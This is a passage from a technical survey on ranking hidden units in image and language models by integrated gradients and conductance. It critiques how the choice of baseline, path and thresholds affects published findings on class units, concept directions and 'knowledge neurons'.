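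We can apply a similar control to the credits themselves by subtracting each unit's average credit over all classes, as in the MNIST test. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the raw score of every class, while another adds 2 to "zebra" and nothing to the other classes. The first unit ranks higher for "zebra," but it has no effect on the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. After the subtraction, the first unit's credit for "zebra" is 0 and the second's is almost 2.

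### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They wrote it for input features and left out work on internal circuits, so the right-hand column below adapts their items to hidden units.

| Item | What to report for a ranking of hidden units |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Whether the credits explain a raw score, a probability or a loss, for one input or an average over many |
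| Features | Whether a unit is a single number or a whole filter, and whether the ranking uses signed or absolute credits |
| Baseline | The exact baseline, or the distribution and the number of samples |
| Meaning of absence | The replacement values in any ablation |
| Path | Where the interpolation takes place, its path and the number of steps |
| Axioms | Which ones hold, including whether the credits should match the change in output |
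| Approximation | Numerical error, random seeds and variation between runs |
| Sanity checks | What happens to the ranking when the model's weights or training labels are random |
| Evidence | At least one test of faithfulness, such as ablation, and one of stability |
| Known failures | Problems likely in this setting, such as saturation or unnatural intermediate inputs |

If a sanity check randomizes all the weights, a hidden unit such as unit 17 no longer computes what it did before, so its old and new ranks aren't comparable. Randomizing only the layers above the units avoids this problem, because it changes the units' effects on the output but not their activations. A ranking that hardly changes under this test reflects how active the units are rather than their effects on the output.

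## Units credited with a class or concept in image models

A ranking for one photograph shows which units contributed to that photograph's score. To call a unit a "lemon unit," researchers need many photographs. They usually compute each unit's credit for the lemon class on every picture of a lemon, average the results, and sort the units by average. Then they test the list by removing the top units to see whether the network stops recognizing lemons, or by training a small classifier on only those units' activations.

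Averaging credit over many pictures reduces the influence of details specific to single pictures, such as a hand holding the lemon, but it can also hide what a unit does. A unit with a credit of +2 on half the lemon pictures and −2 on the other half averages 0, the same as a unit with no effect.

The effect of the baseline doesn't average out. Suppose the layer feeds directly into the raw class score, so that each unit's credit is its weight times its change from the baseline. The average credit over the class is then

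$$\bar C_j = w_j\big(\bar h_j - h_j(x')\big),$$

where $\bar h_j$ is the unit's mean activation over lemon pictures. Let a unit for brightness average 5 on lemons and a unit for the texture of the peel average 3, both with a weight of 1. If neither responds to a black picture, their credits from a black baseline are 5 and 3. If a white picture activates the brightness unit at 4 and the texture unit at 0, their credits from a white baseline are 1 and 3. Adding more lemons will never reconcile the two rankings, because every picture shares the same baseline.

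### Filters in an Inception network

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet photographs, using it to credit filters in nine layers of an Inception network for the raw score of the top label. For each photograph, they ablated the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and compared the drop in the score with the filter's conductance. They repeated this with three other methods of assigning credit.

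| Score | Correlation with ablation |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Activation did badly partly because a ReLU's output is never negative, even when the filter lowers the class score. Internal influence, which averages the gradient without multiplying it by the unit's change in activation, did better here than in a text classifier the same researchers tested, where its correlation was −0.43.

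Ablating filters one at a time favors gradient times activation, as explained earlier. This test is therefore good evidence against the two lowest-ranked scores, but it can't show which of the top two is better.

In a harder test, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed several filters together. On average, they had to remove only 3.7 high-conductance filters to change the predicted label. Ten were enough for 97 of the 100 photographs, and the most needed for any photograph was 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only 5 photographs. The paper gives no corresponding figures for random filters or for gradient times activation, the strongest competing method.

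A ranking that pools several layers is also biased toward filters in the narrower layers. Each layer's conductances add up to the same total, and the layers of this network have between 256 and 1,024 filters, so a filter in the narrowest layer gets four times as much credit, on average, as one in the widest.

The step from single pictures to classes came in a feature-selection experiment. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five labels: five dog breeds, five kinds of water vessel, and two random sets. For each label they used about 30 pictures for training and 20 for evaluation. They added up each filter's scores over the training pictures of a label, kept the filters with the highest totals for any label, and trained a linear classifier on those filters. Guessing would give 20 percent accuracy. Over all four sets, the accuracies in percent were:

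| Score used to pick filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |

Conductance scored highest with every number of filters, most clearly with five. On one random set (matchstick, meerkat, ruffed grouse, cheeseburger and toaster), it scored 88.1 percent with five filters, against 67.9 percent for gradient times activation. But the scores were closer on the water vessels, where internal influence reached 72.0 percent with 15 filters and conductance 70.7 percent. That is a difference of one picture if the evaluation set had 82, as the percentages suggest.

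High accuracy here means that the selected filters carry information about the class, but it doesn't prove that the network uses that information, so this experiment complements the ablations and can't replace them. Some filters selected for one class also had high conductance for images of another. This happened with a "meerkat" filter on a picture of a titi monkey and a "cheeseburger" filter on a picture of a bagel. Others served many labels, including one that highlighted glare and another that highlighted red areas.

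Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks. They compare scoring rules, but they don't try other baselines or any path other than the straight line.

### Separate credits for each pair of classes

Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues built a tool that ranks units for each class and tried it on pictures from a Mars rover (*Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*, 2022). They trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, to tell apart close-up rocks, distant landscapes, drill holes, rover parts and the sun. They computed hidden-layer integrated gradients from a baseline of zero activations because zero is a ReLU's minimum output, and they took this to represent the absence of a feature.

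The tool averages a unit's credit for output $j$ over the pictures whose true class is $k$:

$$E^k_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[A_{ij}(x)\mid y = k\big].$$

With five classes, each unit gets 25 numbers, one for each pairing of a picture's class with an output class. These numbers distinguish a unit that helps the network recognize a class from one that pushes every picture toward that class. For example, one high-ranked unit raised "distant landscape" on pictures of landscapes and lowered the other four classes. But it also raised "distant landscape" on pictures of the sun, where it lowered the correct class.

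To rank units overall, the tool credits them for reducing the loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. This gives more weight to units that help with pictures the network is less sure about. Raising $p_y$ by 0.002 reduces the loss by about 0.004 when $p_y$ is 0.5, but by only about 0.002 when $p_y$ is 0.95.

The researchers listed the top 5 percent of units for each class and found that most of them were on only one list. They concluded that most of these units served a single class. But if the five lists had been random, about 90 percent of the units on them would also have been on only one. The lack of overlap is still evidence against a group of units that is central to every class.

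Pruning gives better evidence of specialization. In the second dense layer, 3,894 units were active at least once. Setting the top 400 units for "drill hole" to zero reduced accuracy on drill holes to zero and didn't change accuracy on the other four classes. Accuracy on those classes held up until about 3,500 units had been removed. By the end, the network labeled every picture "close-up rock," so its accuracy on that class was perfect.

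### Pruning ResNet-152

In their later work on ResNet-152, a much larger ImageNet classifier, Lundstrom and colleagues switched to conductance with a black image as the baseline. This changed both the baseline and where they interpolated, and neither paper compares the two versions.

They first computed each unit's conductance for the network's confidence in the correct label, averaged over the whole training set. Then they ranked the units by this average, set them to zero in order, and measured accuracy on test images. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked units first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first generally reduced it less than removing units at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference.

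Their explanation is that importance in the late layer is spread evenly over the units, which seems plausible for a network with 1,000 classes. For example, a late unit might get a credit of 1 for lemons and 0 for the other 999 classes, while an early unit gets 0.01 for every class. The late unit's average credit is then 0.001, a tenth of the early unit's, even though the network's score for lemons may depend heavily on the late unit.

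When they ranked units by average conductance on lemons alone, the order of removal affected accuracy in both layers. Removing the highest-ranked units first reduced accuracy on lemons faster than accuracy on the median class, and faster than random removal did. In the late layer, removing the lowest-ranked units first kept accuracy on lemons above the median, whereas random removal had left it well below. In the convolutional layer, removing the lowest-ranked units first soon made accuracy on lemons very high, while accuracy on the median class was lower than under random removal.

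That last result may be less impressive than it looks, because accuracy on lemons is the share of lemon pictures that the network labels "lemon." The lowest-ranked units lower the lemon score, so a network without them may also label many other pictures "lemon," much as the pruned AlexNet labeled everything a rock. Counting the false lemons would show whether this happens.

### Units behind one region of a picture

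Lundstrom and colleagues also asked which units get credit for a single object. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they drew a box around the right-hand one and ranked the units of a convolutional layer by the part of their conductance that comes from pixels inside the box. For comparison, they ranked the same units by their conductance for the whole picture.

| Units removed | Confidence | Where the pixel credit went |
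|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9809 | Mostly on and around the boxed light |
| Top 1 percent for the whole picture | 0.9391 | Scattered over a broad area, positive and negative |
| Top 1 percent for the boxed light | 0.9958 | To the other traffic light |

Removing the units for the boxed traffic light made the network slightly more confident, even though those units had received much of the credit. They were unnecessary because the other traffic light was enough. This is a real example of the two-unit network in which either unit can produce the full output.

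Removing more units in the order of the region ranking made the summed credit inside the box negative, while the credit outside it stayed positive. The total remained high until half the units were gone. With the whole-picture ranking, the total fell quickly. The two rankings differed similarly on a photograph of a fireboat.

They repeated the test on a small network that classifies clothing, using the heel as the region and averaging over all sneakers. When they removed the top heel units first, credit fell inside the box and rose outside it. This network uses tanh units, which can be negative, so the argument that zero means "no feature present" doesn't carry over from ResNet-152.

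Except for the confidence figures, these tests measure success with the same kind of credit used to rank the units. They show that the region ranking finds units that pass on credit from the box when the baseline is a black image. Another baseline could give the box itself a different amount of credit.

### Scoring a concept as a direction

A concept such as "striped" needn't correspond to any one unit. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) combines integrated gradients with an older method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations for example pictures of a concept from its activations for other pictures. It represents the concept by the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, $v_C$. It then reports how often, over many pictures, the gradient of the class score along $v_C$ is positive.

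TCAV can make an irrelevant concept look important. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to classify red or green bars as vertical or horizontal. Changing a bar's color altered the output by only 0.0011 on average, yet color's TCAV score was significant in two of the three layers. A linear classifier could identify the color perfectly from the activations, even though the network made almost no use of it.

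Their replacement, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity, follows the straight line from a baseline vector $a'$ to the actual activations $a$. With $h$ for the class probability and $v_C$ scaled to length 1, the score is

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C = \big((a - a')\cdot v_C\big)\int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\cdot v_C\,d\alpha .$$

If we rotate the layer's axes so that the concept's direction $v_C$ becomes the first axis, the concept's score is the hidden-layer integrated-gradients credit of the first coordinate. The scores of several concepts don't add up to the change in output, because the concepts' directions can overlap and usually don't span the layer.

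We also can't tell from a concept's score which units are responsible. Suppose a layer has two units that both go from 0 to 1, and the output is $2h_1$. The units get credits of 2 and 0. Along a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8), the activations change by 1.4 and the gradient is 1.2, so the concept gets 1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68. That is most of the total credit of 2, although the direction gives more weight to the second unit, which has no effect on the output.

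A positive score means that the change along $v_C$ raised the output, whether the picture gained or lost the concept. Replacing $v_C$ with $-v_C$ changes the sign of both factors in the formula, so the score stays the same. With a fixed baseline such as a black picture, "from red to green" and "from green to red" therefore get identical scores.

### Baselines that remove a concept

Schrouff and colleagues tried the usual black, white, noise, mean and maximum entropy baselines, and added two that remove the concept from the activations. The concept-forgetting baseline moves a chosen distance against the concept direction:

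$$a' = a - \lambda v_C .$$

The concept-occluding baseline moves exactly as far as the boundary of the concept classifier, where the classifier can no longer tell whether the concept is present:

$$a' = a - (a\cdot v_C + b)\,\frac{v_C}{\lVert v_C\rVert^2} .$$

Here $b$ is the classifier's bias, and $v_C$ need not have length 1. Moving twice as far gives a mirror image, with as much evidence against the concept as the original had for it.

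With either baseline, only the coordinate along $v_C$ changes. By completeness it gets all the credit, so no integral is necessary:

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C = h(a) - h(a').$$

This is the single-unit path with a direction in place of the unit, and the score is the effect of ablating the concept. The score depends on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is very small, every concept scores near zero, and if it is very large, almost any direction can change the prediction and appear relevant. Schrouff and colleagues used $\lambda = 100$ in one set of experiments and left tuning it to later work.

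A second closed form applies to the last layer of a two-class network with output $\sigma(w\cdot a + b)$, where $b$ is now the output's own bias. The maximum entropy baseline is the nearest point at which the output is ½, so $a - a'$ is parallel to $w$. Both factors of the score are then proportional to the cosine of the angle between $v_C$ and $w$, and with $v_C$ of length 1,

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C = \left(\frac{v_C\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)^2\big(\sigma(w\cdot a + b) - \tfrac12\big).$$

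If the cosine is 0.5 and the predicted probability is 0.9, the concept's score is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Because the cosine is squared, the score is sensitive to a badly estimated direction. If noise in the example pictures reduces the cosine from 0.8 to 0.2, the score falls to a sixteenth of its value. With a concept-forgetting baseline and a roughly linear output, it would fall only to a quarter, because the distance moved along $v_C$ is fixed. This may be why adding flipped and recolored copies of the concept pictures improved the concept-forgetting results in most layers but barely helped with a black baseline.

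Moving activations along $v_C$ is not the same as removing stripes from a photograph, because there may be no picture that produces the baseline activations. Schrouff and colleagues also found a picture that looked identical to the original but flipped the concept classifier's output, while the network's prediction stayed the same.

### How the choice of baseline changed the concept scores

On the bars, several supposedly neutral baselines were not neutral. The network gave a white picture a 100 percent probability of being vertical and a black one 62 percent. Noise pictures averaged 60 percent, but most individual ones came out near 0 or 100. The mean picture got 66 percent, but the mean of the activations for the same data fell on the other side of the decision, at 1 to 6 percent depending on the layer.

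Schrouff and colleagues compared baselines using a contrast score, where higher is better. They took a concept's average score in a network trained to recognize it and subtracted its highest average score for any class in a network whose task doesn't depend on the concept.

| Layer | Orientation, black | Orientation, maximum entropy | Color, black | Color, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
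| 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

They describe these results as relatively consistent, and all of them are clearly positive. But the layer where a concept appears to matter most depends on the baseline. Both concepts score highest in the third layer with a black baseline and lowest there with a maximum entropy baseline.

A second dataset pastes objects onto unrelated scenes. Schrouff and colleagues trained one ResNet50 network to name the object and another to name the scene. In the last layer, the median contrast scores were:

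| Concept | Concept-forgetting | Black | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Backpack | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Changing the baseline changed the size of the scores more than tenfold and reordered them. "Bamboo forest" ranks first with the concept-forgetting baseline and last with the maximum-entropy baseline, and "bird" does the reverse. The 95 percent intervals for these two concepts don't overlap in either column, though those of many neighboring concepts do. Each score is for the concept's own class, so the ranking doesn't compare different concepts for a single class.

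The main results for real photographs of zebras use a white baseline. The concept "striped" scored high and "horse" somewhat lower, while "dotted" and "zigzagged" were indistinguishable from directions trained on shuffled labels. Stripes scored higher in a close-up than in a distant shot. Schrouff and colleagues report that a black baseline gave consistent results, so the baseline doesn't always matter as much as it did on the synthetic pictures.

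### Recent work on units

Of the experiments above, only those on concept directions compare baselines, and none compares paths. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to change only the baseline or only the path and then compare rankings of single units in an image model, but some come close.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, changed which units move together. They studied the feed-forward neurons of two vision transformers with nearly the same architecture, one pretrained with labels and the other by filling in hidden parts of pictures. When they raised one neuron at a time from zero, the top neurons of the two networks had almost opposite distributions over the layers. Wang and colleagues thought that scoring neurons separately missed how information passes from layer to layer. They therefore chose one neuron per layer and raised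 the whole set from zero together, with the joint score

$$\Big(\sum_n h_n\Big)\int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial F(\alpha h_1,\dots,\alpha h_N)}{\partial h_l}\,d\alpha .$$

One study found that images of the same category tend to share influential neurons, and that similar categories have similar sets. But its formula multiplies each neuron's gradient by the summed activations of all the neurons in the set, instead of only its own activation. Suppose the output equals $h_2$, so $h_1$ has no effect, and that $h_1 = 10$ and $h_2 = 1$. Raising both from zero to these values changes the output by 1, but the joint score is (10 + 1) × 1 = 11. A very active neuron can therefore be included in the set without affecting the prediction.

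Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, look for a smallest set of last-layer units that guarantees the predicted class, whatever values between 0 and 1 the other units take. ("Smallest" means that they can't drop any member without losing the guarantee.) Let $\Delta_q$ be the difference between unit $q$'s weights for the predicted class and for a rival class. Fixing the unit at its actual value $x_q$ improves the worst case by

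$$g_q = x_q\Delta_q - \min(0, \Delta_q).$$

This equals the unit's integrated-gradients credit for the difference between the two class scores. The baseline is 0 if the unit favors the predicted class and 1 if it favors the rival, so each unit in effect gets its own least favorable baseline. In a network that classifies cats, dogs and birds, the most compact sets contained 354 of 512 units on average. Dhamdhere and colleagues could change a prediction by removing about four filters, but guaranteeing that a prediction holds for every possible combination of the other units evidently takes far more. Hoarau and colleagues show the selected units as a heatmap using integrated gradients from a black image, and they don't vary that baseline.

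*FlyHack* (2026) also varies the replacement value, but for connections instead of units. It applies integrated gradients to a vision model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of connections between real neurons. For two of the model's behaviors, credits from a zero baseline had rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.61 with the effects of setting connections to zero. When the test replaced connections with counterfactual values, the correlations fell to 0.22 and −0.06. The replacement value made little difference at the top of the ranking, where about nine of the 20 highest-ranked connections were among the 20 most important in both tests.

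Researchers now compare many more baselines for pixel attributions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests twelve and finds that their effects depend on the network. On one measure of map quality, uniform noise scored higher than a zero image on the EVA-02 network (0.618 against 0.591) but lower on ResNet101 (0.455 against 0.489).

Kim and colleagues varied the baseline and the path together, as a study of hidden units would need to do. They used 500 ImageNet pictures and scored the pixel rankings by restoring and deleting pixels, as before.

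| Path | Zero | Mean picture | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each path did best with a different baseline. The guided path did better than the straight line when the baseline was zero or the mean image, but worse when it was the blurred copy, so comparing paths from one baseline doesn't show which would do better from another.

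## Neurons credited with a fact or a task in language models

Researchers have used integrated gradients to look for the neurons that let a language model complete a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___," mostly in the feed-forward layers. At each token position, a feed-forward layer computes the activations of a few thousand neurons, multiplies each activation by a fixed vector for that neuron, and returns the sum. A neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the sum, so zero seems a natural baseline.

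### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied a version of BERT that has 12 feed-forward layers with 3,072 neurons each. They scored the neurons at the position of the blank, using the formula

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $\bar w$ is the neuron's actual activation, and $P(a)$ is the probability of the correct answer when we set this neuron to $a$. They approximated the integral with 20 steps. To find the neurons for a fact, they then did the following:

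1. They wrote the fact as several different prompts, about nine on average.
2. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. They kept only those neurons that passed this threshold for a large enough share of the prompts, at first 70 percent.

The last step is meant to remove neurons that respond to the wording or grammar of one prompt. Dai and colleagues adjusted the required share for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The resulting average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore mostly reflects this tuning and doesn't measure how many neurons BERT uses for a fact.

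Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation and applied the same filter, the averages were 2.85 and 1.92.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. With neurons chosen by activation, both changes were below 2 percent. This is good evidence that the scores identify more influential neurons than activation does. But the test compared the scores only with activation, so we can't tell whether a single gradient would have done as well. The test also replaced activations with zero, the same value as the baseline, so it couldn't reveal a problem with that baseline.

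In a test without that limitation, Dai and colleagues collected texts from web pages that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, and masked the answer. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts collected for the subject alone and −0.018 on random ones. For the neurons chosen by activation, the three averages were nearly the same (2.472, 2.312 and 2.244).

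### One neuron at a time, or a whole layer?

The printed formula varies one neuron and holds the others fixed. The score along this single-unit path equals the drop in probability when we set that neuron to zero.

The reported running time suggests that the program scaled all the neurons in a layer together instead of separately. Finding the neurons for one fact took 13.3 seconds with nine prompts. Scaling 36,864 neurons separately through 20 steps for each prompt would require about 6.6 million gradient computations, or half a million per second, far more than the V100 graphics chips used could plausibly manage. Scaling the neurons in each of the 12 layers together requires only 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 computations, or about 160 per second. The program therefore probably computed the published scores along a straight line in each layer, from a vector of zeros to the actual activations.

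The difference matters most when either of two neurons is enough on its own, as in the earlier network. With the printed formula, both would score 0 and neither would be listed as a knowledge neuron, but with joint scaling they would share the credit.

Joint scaling makes the scores of a layer's neurons add up to the effect of setting them all to zero at the blank, and this effect differs between layers. Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in the last few layers. Under joint scaling, this may partly reflect how much the answer depends on each of those layers as a whole, since the threshold compares scores from all layers.

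### Baselines from altered prompts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, replaced the zero baseline with activations from altered prompts. They replace one word at a time in a prompt such as "The capital of Tanzania is", using the mask token in models like BERT and the end-of-sequence token in models that predict the next word. Each altered prompt gives every neuron a baseline activation. They compute a neuron's credit from each baseline, add up the credits, and divide by the total for the neuron's layer. Replacing one word at a time comes from Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients.

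A small example shows what this could change. Suppose three neurons all have an activation of 1 on the full prompt, and the output rises by 1 for each unit of activation. The first neuron is always active, the second is active whenever the prompt contains "Tanzania," and the third needs both "capital" and "Tanzania." Before the division by the layer's total, their scores are:

| Neuron | Zero baseline | Altered prompts, correct formula | Altered prompts, sum as printed |
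|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Needs "Tanzania" | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Needs "capital" and "Tanzania" | 1 | 2 | 5 |

With the correct formula, the always-active neuron gets no credit, which seems desirable. The third neuron gets twice the credit of the second because removing either of two words switches it off. But the step-by-step sum that Chen and colleagues print multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's full activation rather than by its change from the baseline. In this example, each neuron then gets 1 for each of the five words, and the ranking is the same as with the zero baseline. Their formula for the exact integral contains the difference, so the sum may be a misprint. If their program follows the printed sum, however, the new baseline changes only the points where they take the gradients.

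Dividing each neuron's credit by its layer's total can also change how neurons from different layers rank against each other. If a layer's two neurons have credits of 0.3 and −0.2, the total is 0.1 and the first neuron's score is 3. If the credits are 0.3 and 0.2 in another layer, the total is 0.5 and the first neuron's score is only 0.6.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with that of Dai and colleagues on two multilingual models:

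| Language and model | Zero baseline | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, m-BERT | 3.944 | 4.035 | 2% |
| English, m-GPT | 5.207 | 5.603 | 8% |
| Chinese, m-BERT | 5.579 | 10.285 | 84% |
| Chinese, m-GPT | 5.439 | 7.859 | 44% |

The score is the sum of two ratios. The first is how much suppressing the neurons found for a fact changes the probability of its answer, divided by how much suppressing them changes the probability of the answer for a randomly chosen fact of a different type. The second is the same ratio with the neurons enhanced instead of suppressed. Neurons that affect all facts equally would score about 2.

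A ratio can improve even if the neurons have less influence on the fact. If suppressing one set of neurons changes the probability of the fact by 20 percentage points and that of an unrelated fact by 5, the ratio is 4. If suppressing another set changes them by 10 points and 1 point, the ratio is 10, although the effect on the fact is half as large.

The gains also can't be credited to the baseline alone, because the new method differs in the sum over words, the division by the layer's total, and the thresholds, which Chen and colleagues set separately for each language. The separate thresholds may be one reason the gains are so much larger in Chinese than in English, where the improvement for m-BERT is tiny.

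The same paper describes "degenerate" knowledge neurons, pairs in which suppressing either neuron alone barely affects the answer but suppressing both lowers its probability considerably. They are a real example of two units where either one is enough, so a path that scales a single unit up from zero gives them little credit. Finding them requires a different baseline, joint scaling, or a threshold low enough to include neurons that have little effect on their own.

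### An objection to zero

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, argue against the zero baseline on the grounds that a neuron with an activation of zero still carries information. If a neuron is normally active, an activation of zero does tell us something about the input. But a neuron at zero adds nothing to the layer's output, so zero is still the right baseline for measuring the effect of the neuron's contribution to that output. The objection is stronger if we want to know what distinguishes one prompt from others.

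They also take their baselines from altered prompts, and the sum they print does multiply by the difference in activation. They justify the special tokens by saying that models learn to use them in place of random words. This is true of the mask token but not of the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a text ends.

Their main addition is to score each neuron on several paraphrases in seven languages and favor neurons whose scores are high and stable. They tested this on four models. When they removed the comparison across paraphrases, suppressing or enhancing the neurons had 83 to 87 percent of the effect it had with the full method. They didn't test the baseline this way, so we can't tell from the improvement over the 2023 method whether the baseline helped.

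Their erasure experiment also raises doubts about how specific the neurons are. They set the weights belonging to the selected neurons to zero and checked whether the model lost the fact. Averaged over seven languages, the results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Neurons erased | Success in erasing the fact | Unrelated answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 68.23% | 10.12% |
| 2023 method | 50.29% | 9.16% |
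| Random neurons | 40.85% | 7.10% |

The new method clearly beats choosing neurons at random, but erasing random neurons already succeeds in about two fifths of cases. By the paper's definition of the last column, about 90 percent of unrelated answers also changed, whichever neurons were erased. An edit this damaging is weak evidence of where the model stores a particular fact.

### The same fact in other words

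If a fact has its own neurons, different wordings of it should identify the same ones. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with 27,610 facts. They computed a separate list of knowledge neurons for each wording of a fact. The fact's consistency score is the number of neurons on at least two of its lists, divided by the number on at least one. They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1.

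They tried three methods for finding the neurons: the zero baseline, an adaptation of Enguehard's method, and their own earlier method with the end-of-sequence token. The table gives the percentage of facts that each method classed as inconsistent.

| Model | Zero baseline | Enguehard, adapted | End-of-sequence baseline | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44 | 46 | 47 | 42 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60 | 61 | 60 | 55 |
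| Llama 3 8B | 84 | 85 | 82 | 77 |

The choice of method makes very little difference here. For Llama 3, the three methods give the same result for 77 percent of facts, compared with about 59 percent if their results were independent, so they mostly flag the same facts. The study doesn't compare which neurons they list. All three are versions of integrated gradients, so they may share a weakness that makes the lists unstable.

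The consistency score can be low even when one neuron appears for every wording of a fact. Suppose a fact has eight wordings with five neurons each, and one neuron is on all eight lists while the rest appear only once. The lists then contain 33 different neurons, and the score is 1/33, or 0.03. The fact counts as inconsistent, although the filter that Dai and colleagues used would have kept the shared neuron.

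When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons found for one wording of an inconsistent fact in Llama 3, the model still answered 96 percent of the other wordings correctly. For consistent facts, it still answered 70 percent correctly. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings of an inconsistent fact lowered that 96 percent to 60 percent. But it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, and reduced the share of unrelated answers preserved from 90 to 50 percent.

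They conclude that which neurons are credited depends on the query rather than the fact, and that the model's attention layers help select them. For most facts in Llama 3, the evidence supports this explanation better than one based on a fixed set of four neurons. A list of neurons computed from a single prompt is therefore best read as applying only to that prompt.

### Neurons for truth

Some studies look for neurons behind a whole task or a general ability. Li, Cao and colleagues (*Truth Neurons*, 2025) gave six language models questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect answer, labeled A and B in random order. For every neuron in the attention and feed-forward layers, they subtracted its credit for the probability of the wrong letter from its credit for the probability of the correct letter.

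Both credits use the same straight path, so subtracting one from the other gives exactly the credit for the difference in probability. Averaging over many questions with the answers in random order also removes neurons that raise the probability of the letter A regardless of the question.

The formula starts from each neuron's activation on a "baseline input," but the paper doesn't specify that input. A different baseline can reverse the sign of a neuron's credit, as it did for the brightness and darkness units. Without knowing the baseline, nobody can reproduce the list or say what the formula compares the prompt with.

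Another problem is how Li and colleagues chose their thresholds. They kept neurons that scored above a certain percentage of the highest score on at least 40 percent of the questions. They started with 20 percent of the highest score and adjusted this threshold for each model until suppressing the neurons noticeably changed performance but left the model able to follow instructions. The final values ranged from 1 to 25 percent. They selected the neurons on one half of the data and tested whether the scores differed from zero on the other, but this doesn't correct for choosing the threshold by its effect on performance.

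Suppression lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA in all six models, while suppressing the same number of random neurons changed it by less than one percentage point. Three of the models show how much the effect varies:

| Model | Neurons suppressed | TruthfulQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.15% → 43.31% | 61.29% → 53.85% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 35 | 65.67% → 58.59% | 62.10% → 62.70% |
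| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.76% → 49.38% | 50.81% → 28.13% |

MMLU tests factual knowledge with four answer options, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. Li and colleagues take the losses on MMLU as a sign that the neurons encode truthfulness in general, but the OLMo result suggests another explanation. OLMo's TruthfulQA accuracy was near the 50 percent expected from guessing both before and after suppression, while its MMLU accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. In that model at least, the neurons may help with choosing among lettered answers, whether or not the question is about a misconception.

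### A change of baseline in a search model

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024), in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, studied MonoBERT, a cross-encoder that takes a search query and a passage together as input and predicts whether the passage is relevant. They used conductance with 100 steps and treated each output of a linear transformation as a neuron, summed over all tokens.

They chose the baseline by experiment. They measured the gap between the probabilities of "relevant" and "non-relevant" on 1,000 examples, because a neutral baseline should bring this gap close to zero.

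| Input | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Original query and passage | 1 |
| Padding tokens in place of the query only | 1 |
| Zero vectors in place of the query only | 1 |
| Zero vectors in place of everything | 0.67 |
| Padding tokens in place of everything | 0.21 |

They chose the last option. When they repeated the study with a zero-vector baseline, more of the important neurons were in the middle layers and fewer in the last two. The largest effects of removing neurons were also weaker, but the conclusions stayed the same. This is one of the few studies to test how changing the baseline affects a ranking of single neurons. They describe the result only in words and don't report how many neurons the two rankings shared.

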